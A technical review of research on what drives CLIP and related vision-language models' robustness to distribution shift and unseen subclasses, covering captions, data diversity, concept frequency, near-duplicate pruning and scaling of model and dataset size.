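CLIP's training data is about 300 times larger than ImageNet, covers many more kinds of object and style, and pairs images with captions instead of class labels. Any of these differences could explain CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have trained models on datasets that differ in one respect at a time. Most of these experiments test new styles or settings, such as drawings, so they provide only indirect evidence about unseen subclasses.

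### Captions and labels on the same images

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the captions, the text descriptions used at test time, and the contrastive loss (the objective of matching each image to its own caption). They ruled out size because earlier results showed that training on a random subset of the same data changed models' accuracy but not their effective robustness.

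To isolate the effect of the captions, the researchers needed images that had both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they traced these back and retrieved their titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, over a third of the standard training set. For 94% of them, the text contains the name of the image's class.

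The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on these images either with captions, as in CLIP, or with labels, as an ordinary classifier. The caption-trained models stayed roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models, so captions added little or no effective robustness when the images were the same.

Longer captions improved accuracy on ImageNet. The caption-trained model scored 26.2% with titles alone and 31.5% with titles, descriptions and tags. But its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, barely changed, from 2.6% to 2.7%, so better text about photographs apparently taught the model almost nothing about drawings.

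Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping varied web images but removing most of the language. They pretrained a network on 15 million YFCC images without text, then fine-tuned it with labels found by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. It was about as accurate as CLIP trained on the same collection. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied images. Captions help indirectly by letting developers train on millions of images that nobody has sorted into classes.

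The weak point of the matched comparison is that its models have low accuracy. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet, while the best original CLIP model scored 76.2%. Applying the result to CLIP therefore assumes that the same pattern holds at much higher accuracies.

### Mixing web sources

If image variety is what matters, combining several web collections should help. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on six sources: Flickr (YFCC), general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Reddit (RedCaps), Wikipedia (WIT) and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million image-text pairs.

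No data source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, while RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources followed the same linear trend.

The researchers then combined 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. On both sketches and renditions, the line for the combined data lay between the lines for the two sources. Changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other, and using all 30 million pairs gave about the same line as the even 15-million-pair mixture. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave nearly the same line as training one model on the mixture. A developer can therefore estimate the effect of adding a source without retraining on the combined data.

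A model trained on a mixture of two sources can still be more accurate than a model trained on either one if the mixture is larger, because more data moves a model up its accuracy trend line. But adding a second source reduced the effective robustness that the better source provided. "Diversity" is therefore too vague to explain CLIP's advantage. A source helps with a particular shift if the model learns something relevant to that shift from it, and adding pictures from elsewhere on the web may not help.

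### Quantity, label detail and subclasses

Those CLIP models were zero-shot classifiers. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues instead asked which properties of the pretraining data still matter after fine-tuning, in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023). They used the camera-trap photographs on which Miller and colleagues had found separate lines for pretrained and from-scratch networks. The task is to identify 182 animal species in photographs from new cameras. Ramanujan's team pretrained networks on altered versions of ImageNet or iNaturalist, fine-tuned them on about 129,000 camera-trap images, and compared the resulting lines.

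| Property | Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Fewer images, down to 25,000 and then 5,000 | Fell, but was still well above training from scratch at 25,000; no better than from scratch at 5,000 |
| Label detail | ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232, 85, 37, 17 and then 5 | Fell slightly at 232 and again at 17; still well above from scratch at 5 |
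| Subject | Only animals or only inanimate objects, about 600,000 images each | About the same |
| Number of classes | Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the images in each | No difference |
| Subclasses per label | Up to three times fewer subclasses, with the same labels and total images | No difference |
| Type of image | Computer-generated fractals instead of photographs | Much lower, even with ten times as many images |

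The result for subject matter is surprising because the task involves only animals. Unlabelled animals in the "object" photographs are unlikely to explain it, since only 1.1% of images in a relabelled ImageNet sample contained both an animal and an object class. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore irrelevant changes in an image from any varied set of photographs.

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that quantity matters most, which seems to contradict Fang and colleagues. But the two experiments differ in what happens after pretraining. Fang and colleagues studied models trained only on the pretraining set, and a random subset of that set contains the same mixture of images. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned every pretrained network on the same camera-trap images. As the pretraining set shrank, those images made up a larger share of the total training data,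 until the network behaved like one trained from scratch. In this sense, cutting the quantity resembles changing the proportions in Nguyen and colleagues' mixtures.

In the row on subclasses, a network pretrained on a few breeds labelled "dog" did as well as one pretrained on up to three times as many. This is not direct evidence about Dalmatians, because the new cameras photographed species from the same list, so the test did not require recognising an unfamiliar kind of animal. When Su and colleagues tested unseen subclasses, adding training subclasses helped considerably, even with the number of images fixed. More breeds may help little with a new camera angle but a lot with recognising another breed. Neither study settles the matter, because neither varied the subclasses in the pretraining data and then tested unseen ones.

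### The dispute over captions

Other researchers found that captions matter more than Fang and colleagues had concluded. *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) describes a study by Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues that compared CLIP-style training with training on images alone. They froze the networks and fitted linear probes for new tasks. The caption-trained networks did better when there was enough pretraining data and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

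The probe study doesn't directly contradict Fang and colleagues, who compared captions with class labels and controlled for source accuracy. The probe study compared captions with no labels and measured performance on new tasks. Captions could teach more useful features in general without raising a model above the line.

Feuer and colleagues ran a comparison closer to that of Fang and colleagues. They trained ordinary classifiers on web images, labeling each image with a class name found in its caption and discarding images without a match. They compared these classifiers with CLIP-style models trained on the captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style models on LAION and Conceptual Captions, but always less robust on YFCC. These results held at both low and high accuracies.

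It is unclear why the datasets disagree, but the quality of the captions may contribute. Udandarao and colleagues searched for a list of concepts in the images of several datasets and, separately, in the captions. In 36% of YFCC pairs, no concept was found in both the image and the caption, compared with 5% in a 400-million-pair version of LAION. A label taken from a single word of the caption is therefore more likely to be wrong in YFCC than in LAION. CLIP also trains on the rest of the caption, which may partly make up for this.

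Feuer and colleagues' YFCC results also show how much the choice of images matters. The last column is the average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Training images | Trained with | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million chosen at random | Captions | 11.9 | 5.4 |
| 2.2 million whose captions name an ImageNet class | Captions | 16.7 | 10.8 |
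| 2.2 million whose captions name an ImageNet class | Labels taken from the captions | 15.1 | 8.4 |

Choosing relevant images doubled the accuracy on shifted data, a gain of 5.4 points. Using full captions instead of labels added 2.4 points. Part of each gain comes with higher ImageNet accuracy, so neither is purely a gain in effective robustness. The comparison is still consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the images matter more, though it also shows that captions can help.

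Part of CLIP's apparent benefit from language may come from its training task. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ordinary ImageNet classifier always chooses among all 1,000 classes, so common classes constantly compete with rare ones. CLIP only has to tell apart the captions in the current batch, and a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions includes only about 600 of the classes. When an ordinary classifier chose among a random subset of classes at each training step, its predictions became much less biased towards common classes, even without captions. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best.

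CLIP models trained on more descriptive captions, made up of titles, descriptions and tags, were more accurate than models trained on fixed phrases containing only the class name, and their accuracy depended less on how common each class was. On current evidence, captions make varied data usable, and detailed ones also improve what a model learns from it, but they don't replace images of the right kind. Captions aren't strictly necessary for unseen subclasses, since MoCo-v2, which was trained without them, did better than the CLIP ResNet-50 on Living-17.

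### How often a concept appears

A more specific explanation of CLIP's success is coverage, the idea that the model recognises Dalmatians, for example, because it has trained on many pictures of them. Udandarao and colleagues tested this by comparing how often concepts appear in datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models. They counted a pair only if both a caption search and an automatic image tagger found the concept.

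Average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of pairs that contain the concept, and a and b depend on the model and task. If b were 10 points, going from 100 pictures of a breed to 1,000 would raise accuracy by 10 points. The next 10 points would take another 9,000 pictures, and the 10 after that another 90,000.

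Models are more accurate on concepts that appear often in the pretraining data, and this does not seem to be only because a larger set of pictures is more likely to include one that closely resembles a test image. When the 50 million image-caption pairs most similar to the test sets were removed from a 200-million-pair version of LAION, the retrained model was considerably less accurate, but its accuracy still rose with concept frequency. The same relation appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions, where the mix of concepts was quite different.

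Concepts are very unevenly represented in web data. Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare across datasets, with correlations between concept frequencies ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. A developer who finds few pictures of an obscure breed in one web dataset will therefore probably find few in another.

Udandarao and colleagues tested rare concepts directly by building a dataset, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not account for the whole drop, because a wormsnake is also hard to tell from other small brown snakes.

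### Why some rare classes do well

Wen and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They ranked ImageNet's classes by how often each appeared in the captions of a pretraining dataset, and again by CLIP's accuracy on each. The correlation between the two rankings was weak, much weaker than for ordinary classifiers, and it weakened further with larger datasets.

For individual classes, accuracy can be only loosely related to the number of matching captions. A search of the 15-million-pair YFCC dataset found fewer than ten matching captions each for 29 ImageNet classes. A CLIP model trained on this data scored between 0% and 100% on these classes, and at least 50% on 12 of them. Two of the classes, both dog breeds, had no matching captions, yet the model correctly labelled 48% of Kuvasz photographs and 20% of Dandie Dinmont terriers. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give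 0.1%. The caption search may have missed some examples, so the dataset could have contained very few examples of these breeds rather than none.

The findings are compatible, because one describes averages and the other describes individual classes. Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts of similar frequency and averaged their accuracy, which removes most of the differences between concepts in the same group. Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, that log₁₀ frequency has a standard deviation of 0.7, and that other influences scatter individual classes by 25 points. The part of accuracy due to frequency then has a standard deviation of 7 points, and the correlation across single classes is

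7 / √(7² + 25²) ≈ 0.27.

Averaging 100 classes in each group shrinks the scatter from 25 points to 2.5, and the correlation across groups becomes

7 / √(7² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.94.

The same data can therefore show both a tight line and a weak correlation. When Wen and colleagues averaged their own results this way, rare classes did worse, with a wide spread around the average.

The link with frequency also depends on which concepts are tested. Wen and colleagues' main analysis covers ImageNet's classes, while Udandarao and colleagues drew concepts from 27 datasets, including specialised ones. Wen and colleagues found a stronger link in other datasets, covering bird species, flowers and satellite images. These may be rare on the web, or too unlike common images for a model to apply what it has learned elsewhere. A wildlife classifier has to distinguish fine-grained categories such as bird species,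 so the weak correlation on ImageNet is not much reassurance.

Naming a subclass is also harder than giving it the right broad label. Wen and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on at least 400 million pairs mostly failed by confusing a class with a few very similar ones. A model that mistakes a Kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, gets the breed wrong but would still be right to answer "dog". Concept frequency probably affects superclass accuracy less than it affects the fine-grained naming in these studies, which didn't measure superclass accuracy.

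### Similar images and missing styles

Coverage can also mean that the pretraining data contains images very similar to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured this by finding the pretraining image most similar to each test image, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close match (a similarity of 0.38) and 69% on those with a near-duplicate.

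This correlation doesn't show that the similar images cause the higher accuracy, because an easily recognised sketch may also be a common type of sketch. The researchers therefore removed the most similar images from LAION and retrained. For each test image t, they found the similarity s(t) of its closest match in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t exceeded s(t). The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's closest matches were.

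Removing the near-matches lowered accuracy only slightly, and CLIP's overall performance remained high. Near-matches therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage on sketches, and something else in the hundreds of millions of remaining images must have helped.

The pruned training data can still include other drawings. For example, the pruning would keep a sketch of a dog in a different pose if it is less similar to the test sketch than some ImageNet photograph is. When the follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed whole styles instead, CLIP lost much of its advantage on sketches and renditions. Together, the experiments suggest that CLIP needs some drawings in its training data, but not near-copies of the test drawings.

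The comparable experiment for subclasses would remove the photographs most like the test Dalmatians from one copy of the pretraining data and every Dalmatian from another. By analogy, we would expect the second removal to lower accuracy on the test Dalmatians more. The analogy isn't exact, because a Dalmatian has more in common with other dogs than a line drawing has with a photograph.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that much of the data did little to improve performance on these tests. A CLIP model trained on 100 million LAION images, selected for their similarity to six ImageNet-based test sets, performed about as well as one trained on 200 million. The discarded images might still help with other tasks.

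Teterwak and colleagues found that accuracy after fine-tuning depends less on whether the pretraining data contained similar images than on how well the pretrained model matched an image to its label. Before fine-tuning, they measured this match as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". On five datasets with held-out styles or locations, accuracy after fine-tuning was almost zero for images with the lowest similarity and close to perfect for those with the highest.

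They then removed images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They split the rest at 0.21 into poorly matched and well-matched images. On the well-matched images, some fine-tuning methods did better than a model trained on the target data. Every method did badly on the poorly matched images, and the newest methods did no better than older ones.

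This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly preserves what the model learned in pretraining. But the score is close to a measure of whether zero-shot CLIP classifies the image correctly, so we should expect it to predict success after fine-tuning. It also doesn't show why a model learned one image well and another badly, since rarity, poor captions and an unusual viewpoint could all lower it.

### Concepts withheld from paired training

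The most direct test of coverage is to withhold a concept completely. Two recent studies did this in a later stage of training, using vision-language models that answer in text. Developers often build these models by connecting an image network to a separately trained language model through a small module, sometimes a single linear layer. The module turns image features into inputs for the language model and is trained on images paired with text. The studies tested whether the combined model could name an object that each part had learned separately but that never appeared in those pairs.

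Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) concluded in *Prompt the Unseen* that pretraining can largely close the gap. They divided the object labels in Visual Genome, a set of photographs with labelled regions, into 1,780 seen and 1,246 unseen labels. They trained only the connecting layer, using the seen labels, and then asked the model to choose the right label for a region from four options. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the gap mostly remains. They removed all pairs showing or mentioning concepts such as "zebra", "pizza" and "umbrella" from the training data, and checked whether the trained model named these objects when describing pictures.

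| Study and model | Task | With the concept in paired training (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter language model | Choose one of four labels | 84.2 | 74.2 |
| Jung and colleagues, 0.6-billion-parameter language model | Choose one of four labels | 74.9 | 59.4 |
| Gideoni and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | Describe the picture | 87.3 | 21.5 |
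| Gideoni and colleagues, 210-million-parameter model | Describe the picture | 84.0 | 1.2 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Jung and colleagues report that their models kept 79% to 88% of their accuracy when tested on unseen labels, but guessing among four options already gives 25%. Subtracting this from both the seen and unseen accuracies lowers the range to between 69% and 83%. The wrong options were also chosen at random, so many were nothing like the object. One of Gideoni and colleagues' models described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". It could well have picked "zebra" from a list where the other options were "clock", "shelf" and "boat".

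The two studies also removed different things from their training data. Jung and colleagues withheld labels, but their training photographs could still show the unlabelled objects in the background. Gideoni and colleagues tried to remove the images too, but about 20 pairs with the spelling "tooth brush" slipped past an early filter, and they were enough for the large model to detect toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter roughly halved the model's accuracy on withheld concepts, so even 21.5% may be too high.

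Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure with a condition on linear maps. Let vᵢ be the image vector for concept i and wᵢ its text vector. A linear layer can send every vᵢ to its wᵢ only if every relation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors:

if Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0, then Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0.

Suppose the image vector for "zebra" equals the vector for "horse" plus the vector for "stripes". A linear layer that maps "horse" and "stripes" to their text vectors must then map "zebra" to the sum of those two text vectors. If the language model represents "zebra" elsewhere, the layer gets it wrong, and training can't correct the error without zebra pairs. The researchers found that such relations often differ between images and text. On analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts over 75% of the time for text models, but less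 than 45% for image models.

They expect the mismatch to persist as models grow, because it comes from differences between what images and text contain. The evidence for this is limited. Replacing the small model's linear layer with more flexible ones barely helped, but the 7-billion-parameter model did much better than the small one. Leakage may explain some of that improvement.

An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that a pretrained text network can help CLIP recognize classes missing from its training images. They removed every image of some classes from ImageNet-Captions and trained CLIP on the rest. CLIP failed on the missing classes when trained from scratch, but did far better with a frozen text network taken from an existing CLIP model. That text network had already trained alongside web images, which probably included the missing classes, so its vectors reflected how things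 look as well as how people write about them. RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text, did not work well in the same role, so training on text alone doesn't seem to be enough.

Jung and colleagues also shrank the paired data in two ways, by removing whole labels or by keeping every label with fewer examples of each. Keeping every label gave higher accuracy on unseen labels at every size from 50% down to 1% of the original. This agrees with Su and colleagues' result for subclasses but differs from Ramanujan and colleagues' result for new cameras. A wider range of categories seems to help when the target contains new categories, and to matter much less when only the photographic conditions change.

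## Whether larger models and datasets narrow the gap

Developers need some idea of what future subclasses will be to choose pretraining data that covers them. Without it, they can still train a larger network or collect more data of the same kind. This usually raises accuracy, but it may or may not narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The table shows the possibilities in an invented example, using the earlier line with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.4.

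| Model | Source accuracy (%) | Average target accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst unseen subclass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80 | 64 | 40 |
| Larger model that stays on the line | 90 | 77 | 56 |
| Larger model that rises above the line | 90 | 84 | 65 |
| Larger model whose worst subclass lags | 90 | 77 | 43 |

If the larger model stays on the line, the gap shrinks from 16 points to 13, but only because source accuracy rises. The model above the line gets 7 more points of target accuracy than its source accuracy predicts. The model in the last row has as good an average as the model on the line. It removes more than a third of the errors on unseen subclasses overall, but only one in twenty on the worst subclass.

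### Larger networks trained on the same data

*CNS-Bench* compares five sizes of DeiT3, an image transformer, all trained on ImageNet. Its test pictures come from an image generator, which the researchers tuned to imitate ImageNet photographs. They added 14 style or weather changes, such as a cartoon look or heavy snow, at increasing strength. The relative corruption error in the table is the extra error these changes cause in a model, divided by the extra error they cause in AlexNet, a much older network.

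| Model | Relative corruption error | Accuracy with no change (%) | Accuracy at the strongest setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 small | 0.747 | 92 | 77 |
| DeiT3 medium | 0.758 | 92 | 78 |
| DeiT3 base | 0.610 | 91 | 79 |
| DeiT3 large | 0.574 | 91 | 80 |
| DeiT3 huge | 0.582 | 92 | 81 |

Larger models mostly lost less accuracy. But they also tend to have higher source accuracy, so the researchers computed a partial correlation, which measures how size and target accuracy vary together after removing the linear effect of source accuracy. With n for size, s for source accuracy and t for target accuracy, it is

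r(n, t | s) = (r_nt − r_ns r_st) / √((1 − r_ns²)(1 − r_st²)).

Suppose that model size has a correlation of 0.8 with target accuracy and 0.9 with source accuracy, and that the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.95. The partial correlation between size and target accuracy, controlling for source accuracy, is then −0.40, even though larger models clearly do better on the shifted data.

For DeiT3, the partial correlation was −0.358. The researchers concluded that higher source accuracy, not the number of parameters, explains the improvement. If so, larger models move along the line, as Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The evidence is thin because the family has only five sizes. All five also scored 91% or 92% on the benchmark's own unchanged pictures, so accuracy on those pictures can't explain why the largest model held up better.

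Larger models don't always do better. In DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, the relative corruption error fell from 0.639 for the small model to 0.349 for the large one, but rose to 0.431 for the even larger "giant" one.

None of these tests introduces a new subclass. The closest comparison is between Kumar and colleagues' two CLIP probes on Living-17, because both networks had the same pretraining data. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the larger ViT-B/16 raised accuracy on unseen subclasses by 9 points but hardly changed the probit distance. Higher source accuracy could explain most of the gain here too, but two networks with different designs aren't enough to establish a trend.

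### Model size and the worst group

Average target accuracy doesn't show whether accuracy on the worst group also improves. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of image and text classifiers and measured error on the worst group. They used ordinary training, which minimises average loss, and gave the models no information about the groups.

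Among pretrained models, larger ones consistently did better on the worst group in two datasets, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues report that worst-group error was about 18% lower with a ResNet-152 than with a ResNet-18. In MultiNLI, a model classifies how one sentence relates logically to another and may treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction. Size made little difference on two CelebA tasks, recognising blond hair and lipstick. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones did no better on any of the four tasks.

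Size therefore helped only with pretraining, and only on some tasks. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes but none for hair colour, so a larger network may have learned more about birds from it. Pham and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also didn't fit a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came with higher overall accuracy.

These results apply only to ordinary training, because earlier work found that larger networks could do worse on rare groups when training gave those groups extra weight. Information about the groups can also affect accuracy on rare groups far more than network size does. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% with ordinary training, compared with 84.6% in earlier work for a method that uses group labels to minimise the worst group's loss.

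### More data with the same recipe

The main public evidence on data quantity comes from models of the original CLIP design. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained such models on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION. To check that the datasets differed mainly in size, they trained a model on 400 million pairs drawn at random from the largest one. It reached 63.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% for the model trained on the separately collected 400-million-pair set.

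Every model in the table below processed 34 billion pairs in total, so models trained on smaller datasets repeated pairs more often. Shifted accuracy is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Because three of these sets omit some of ImageNet's classes, the gaps are useful only for comparing models.

| Image network | Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Probit distance |
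|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 88 million parameters | 80 million | 56.4 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 64.1 | 50.1 | 13.9 | 0.36 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 66.5 | 52.5 | 14.0 | 0.36 |
| ViT-B/16, 87 million parameters | 80 million | 61.3 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 0.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 69.0 | 57.1 | 11.9 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 70.2 | 58.7 | 11.6 | 0.31 |
| ViT-L/14, 304 million parameters | 80 million | 64.8 | 54.2 | 10.6 | 0.27 |
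| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 73.9 | 65.3 | 8.7 | 0.25 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 | 7.7 | 0.23 |

With 25 times as much data, ViT-B/32 gained about 10 points on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, so its gap did not narrow. Only ViT-L/14 gained clearly more on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. Parameter count doesn't explain all the differences between networks. ViT-B/16 is about the same size as ViT-B/32 but divides images into patches 16 pixels wide instead of 32, which preserves more detail. With 2 billion pairs, ViT-B/16's gap is more than two points smaller.

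Extra data apparently does not lift a model above the line, judging by a rough comparison of models with similar ImageNet accuracy. A ViT-B/32 that processed 3 billion pairs from the largest dataset scored 57.4% on ImageNet and 42.4% on the shifted sets. The same network trained on 80 million pairs for the full run scored lower on ImageNet (56.4%) but slightly higher on the shifted sets (43.0%).

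The evidence on network size is mixed. A ViT-L/14 trained on 80 million pairs was 4 points more accurate on the shifted sets than a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million, though the two had nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. But a ViT-L/14 trained briefly on 2 billion pairs scored 68.9% and 57.6%, almost the same as the ViT-B/16 trained on 400 million.

Cherti and colleagues also fitted a power law to the best models at each level of computation,

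E = βC^α,

where E is the error rate, C is the total training computation, and β and α are fitted constants. For the LAION models, α was −0.11 on ImageNet and −0.13 on the shifted sets. Ten times as much computation would therefore multiply the two error rates by 0.78 and 0.74, leaving the ratio between them almost unchanged. Pretraining likewise hardly changed the error ratio on Living-17.

OpenAI's original CLIP models gave an exponent of −0.16 on ImageNet and −0.24 on the shifted sets, so their errors fell faster on the shifted sets. Cherti and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's private training data explains the difference, but they had only three OpenAI models from which to estimate the exponents.

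A larger dataset also didn't help the smaller networks when training was too short. After processing 13 billion pairs, ViT-B/32 was slightly less accurate on ImageNet when trained on 2 billion distinct pairs than on 400 million. After 34 billion, it was 2.4 points more accurate with the larger dataset.

### From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 100 billion pairs in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained SigLIP models, which are similar to CLIP, on the full dataset and on random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from it. Every model processed 100 billion pairs, counting repeats, so a larger dataset meant more distinct pictures of each bird or building, with each picture shown less often. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

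| Test | Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | ViT-H/14 | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Pet breeds, zero-shot | ViT-H/14 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | ViT-H/14 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Bird species, 10 labelled images each | ViT-H/14 | 41.6 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| Bird species, 10 labelled images each | ViT-L/16 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 44.3 |
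| Finding an image's German caption | ViT-H/14 | 29.2 | 22.8 | 21.9 |
| Finding an image's Bengali caption | ViT-H/14 | 88.2 | 61.2 | 56.7 |

Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference on the standard benchmarks as a group (p = 0.9). Accuracy improved more on rarer material. Bengali accounts for about 0.1% of the data, and the error on Bengali captions fell by another 4.5 points, compared with 0.9 for German. Bengali had more errors left to remove, which may partly explain the difference, but Wang and colleagues found only a weak relation between a model's initial accuracy and its gain across 36 languages. They also found significant gains in tests of geographic and cultural variety.

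The bird species test is the most relevant to subclasses, and its result is inconclusive. The largest model's error fell by 2.8 points, but the two smaller models' errors barely changed. On another test, with 101 categories of object, the largest model's error rose from 6.0% to 8.9%, so a change of about three points on one test may be chance. If the bird result is real, it suggests that only a large enough network benefits from the extra pictures, which would agree with the results for ViT-L/14 on LAION.

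These findings show the opposite pattern from the invented example, in which a subclass lagged. At this scale, the average has almost stopped improving, while results on some rare material continue to improve. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would conclude that the last 90 billion pairs had barely helped.

### Fine-grained recognition in multimodal models

Multimodal models that connect an image encoder such as CLIP to a language model can be much worse at naming subclasses than their own encoders.

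*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ImageNet classes, flowers, pet breeds and dishes. Each question offered the correct name and four wrong ones, which a separate CLIP model had picked as the most similar to the image. Molmo averaged 68.4%, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7%. The best model, Qwen2-VL, scored 87.9%, 4.6 points below its encoder.

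General benchmarks barely showed this weakness. Two models that both averaged about 48% on eight sets of questions about images scored 77.3% and 58.1% on the fine-grained test.

Ghosh and colleagues started from LLaVA-1.5, a simple open design, and changed one component at a time to find out which ones matter. The general score in the table is an average over three sets of questions.

| Change, added to those above it | Fine-grained accuracy (%) | General score (%) |
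|---|---|---|
| Starting point, with no pretraining on captions | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Pretrain the connection between encoder and language model on captions | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| Use a stronger language model | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| Use a stronger image encoder | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Train the language model too during caption pretraining | 73.4 | 49.9 |
| For comparison: Qwen2-VL | 87.9 | 62.4 |

A stronger language model improved both scores, while a stronger encoder and training the language model on captions mainly improved fine-grained recognition. Each step added about five points, but the gains were this even only because of the order in which the changes were made. Without caption pretraining, switching to the stronger encoder raised fine-grained accuracy by only 0.1 points with the original language model, while switching to the stronger language model raised it by 8.6.

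The encoder comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the stronger encoder was larger and trained on different data. More detailed captions made little difference.

About 12 points of Qwen2-VL's lead remain after accounting for its final stage of training. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of this to the quantity of pretraining data. Qwen2-VL's developers used 1.4 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or image), while the experiments used 200 to 400 million. This explanation is plausible, but Ghosh and colleagues lacked the resources to test it, and the models also differ in architecture.

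An earlier comparison gives some support to this view. *African or European Swallow?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) tested 12 multimodal models on nine sets of fine-grained categories, with four options per question. The two best models, Idefics-2 and Qwen-VL-Chat, were each pretrained on about 1.5 billion images and averaged 64.1% and 62.4%. LLaVA-1.5, pretrained on 560,000 images, averaged 46.8%.

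Training on many images was not enough, though. InternLM-XComposer2 was trained on more than a billion images but averaged 51.3% accuracy, and Idefics-1 was trained on 350 million but did worse than LLaVA-1.5. In smaller controlled experiments, Geigle and colleagues found that recognition improved when captions named the relevant objects.

Qwen-VL-Chat scored much lower on a wide range of species than on familiar pets. It chose the correct breed for 87.8% of cats and dogs, but the correct name for only 48.5% of images in a set of 1,322 kinds of animal. Rarity probably contributes to the lower score, but a longer list of animals also includes more wrong answers that resemble the right one.

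### What carries over from CLIP encoders

Results on CLIP encoders are most useful for estimating the limit on what a multimodal model can recognise. If the encoder stays frozen and its features don't distinguish two breeds, the language model can't tell them apart from the image. Geigle and colleagues compared three models with their frozen encoders and found that the encoder's zero-shot accuracy was an upper bound on the model's accuracy. How close a model gets to this bound depends on the later training that connects the encoder to the language model, which experiments on CLIP alone don't cover. The gaps of 18 points for Molmo and 4.6 for Qwen2-VL show how much this can vary.

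Findings about the subclass gap are harder to apply to general-purpose multimodal models. These models usually have no separate labelled training set for the task, so there is no clear division between seen and unseen subclasses and no source accuracy to compare with a baseline.

These tests also require the exact subclass instead of the broad label, so a model that scores low on identifying breeds may still assign unseen subclasses to the correct broad label, which is what BREEDS measures.

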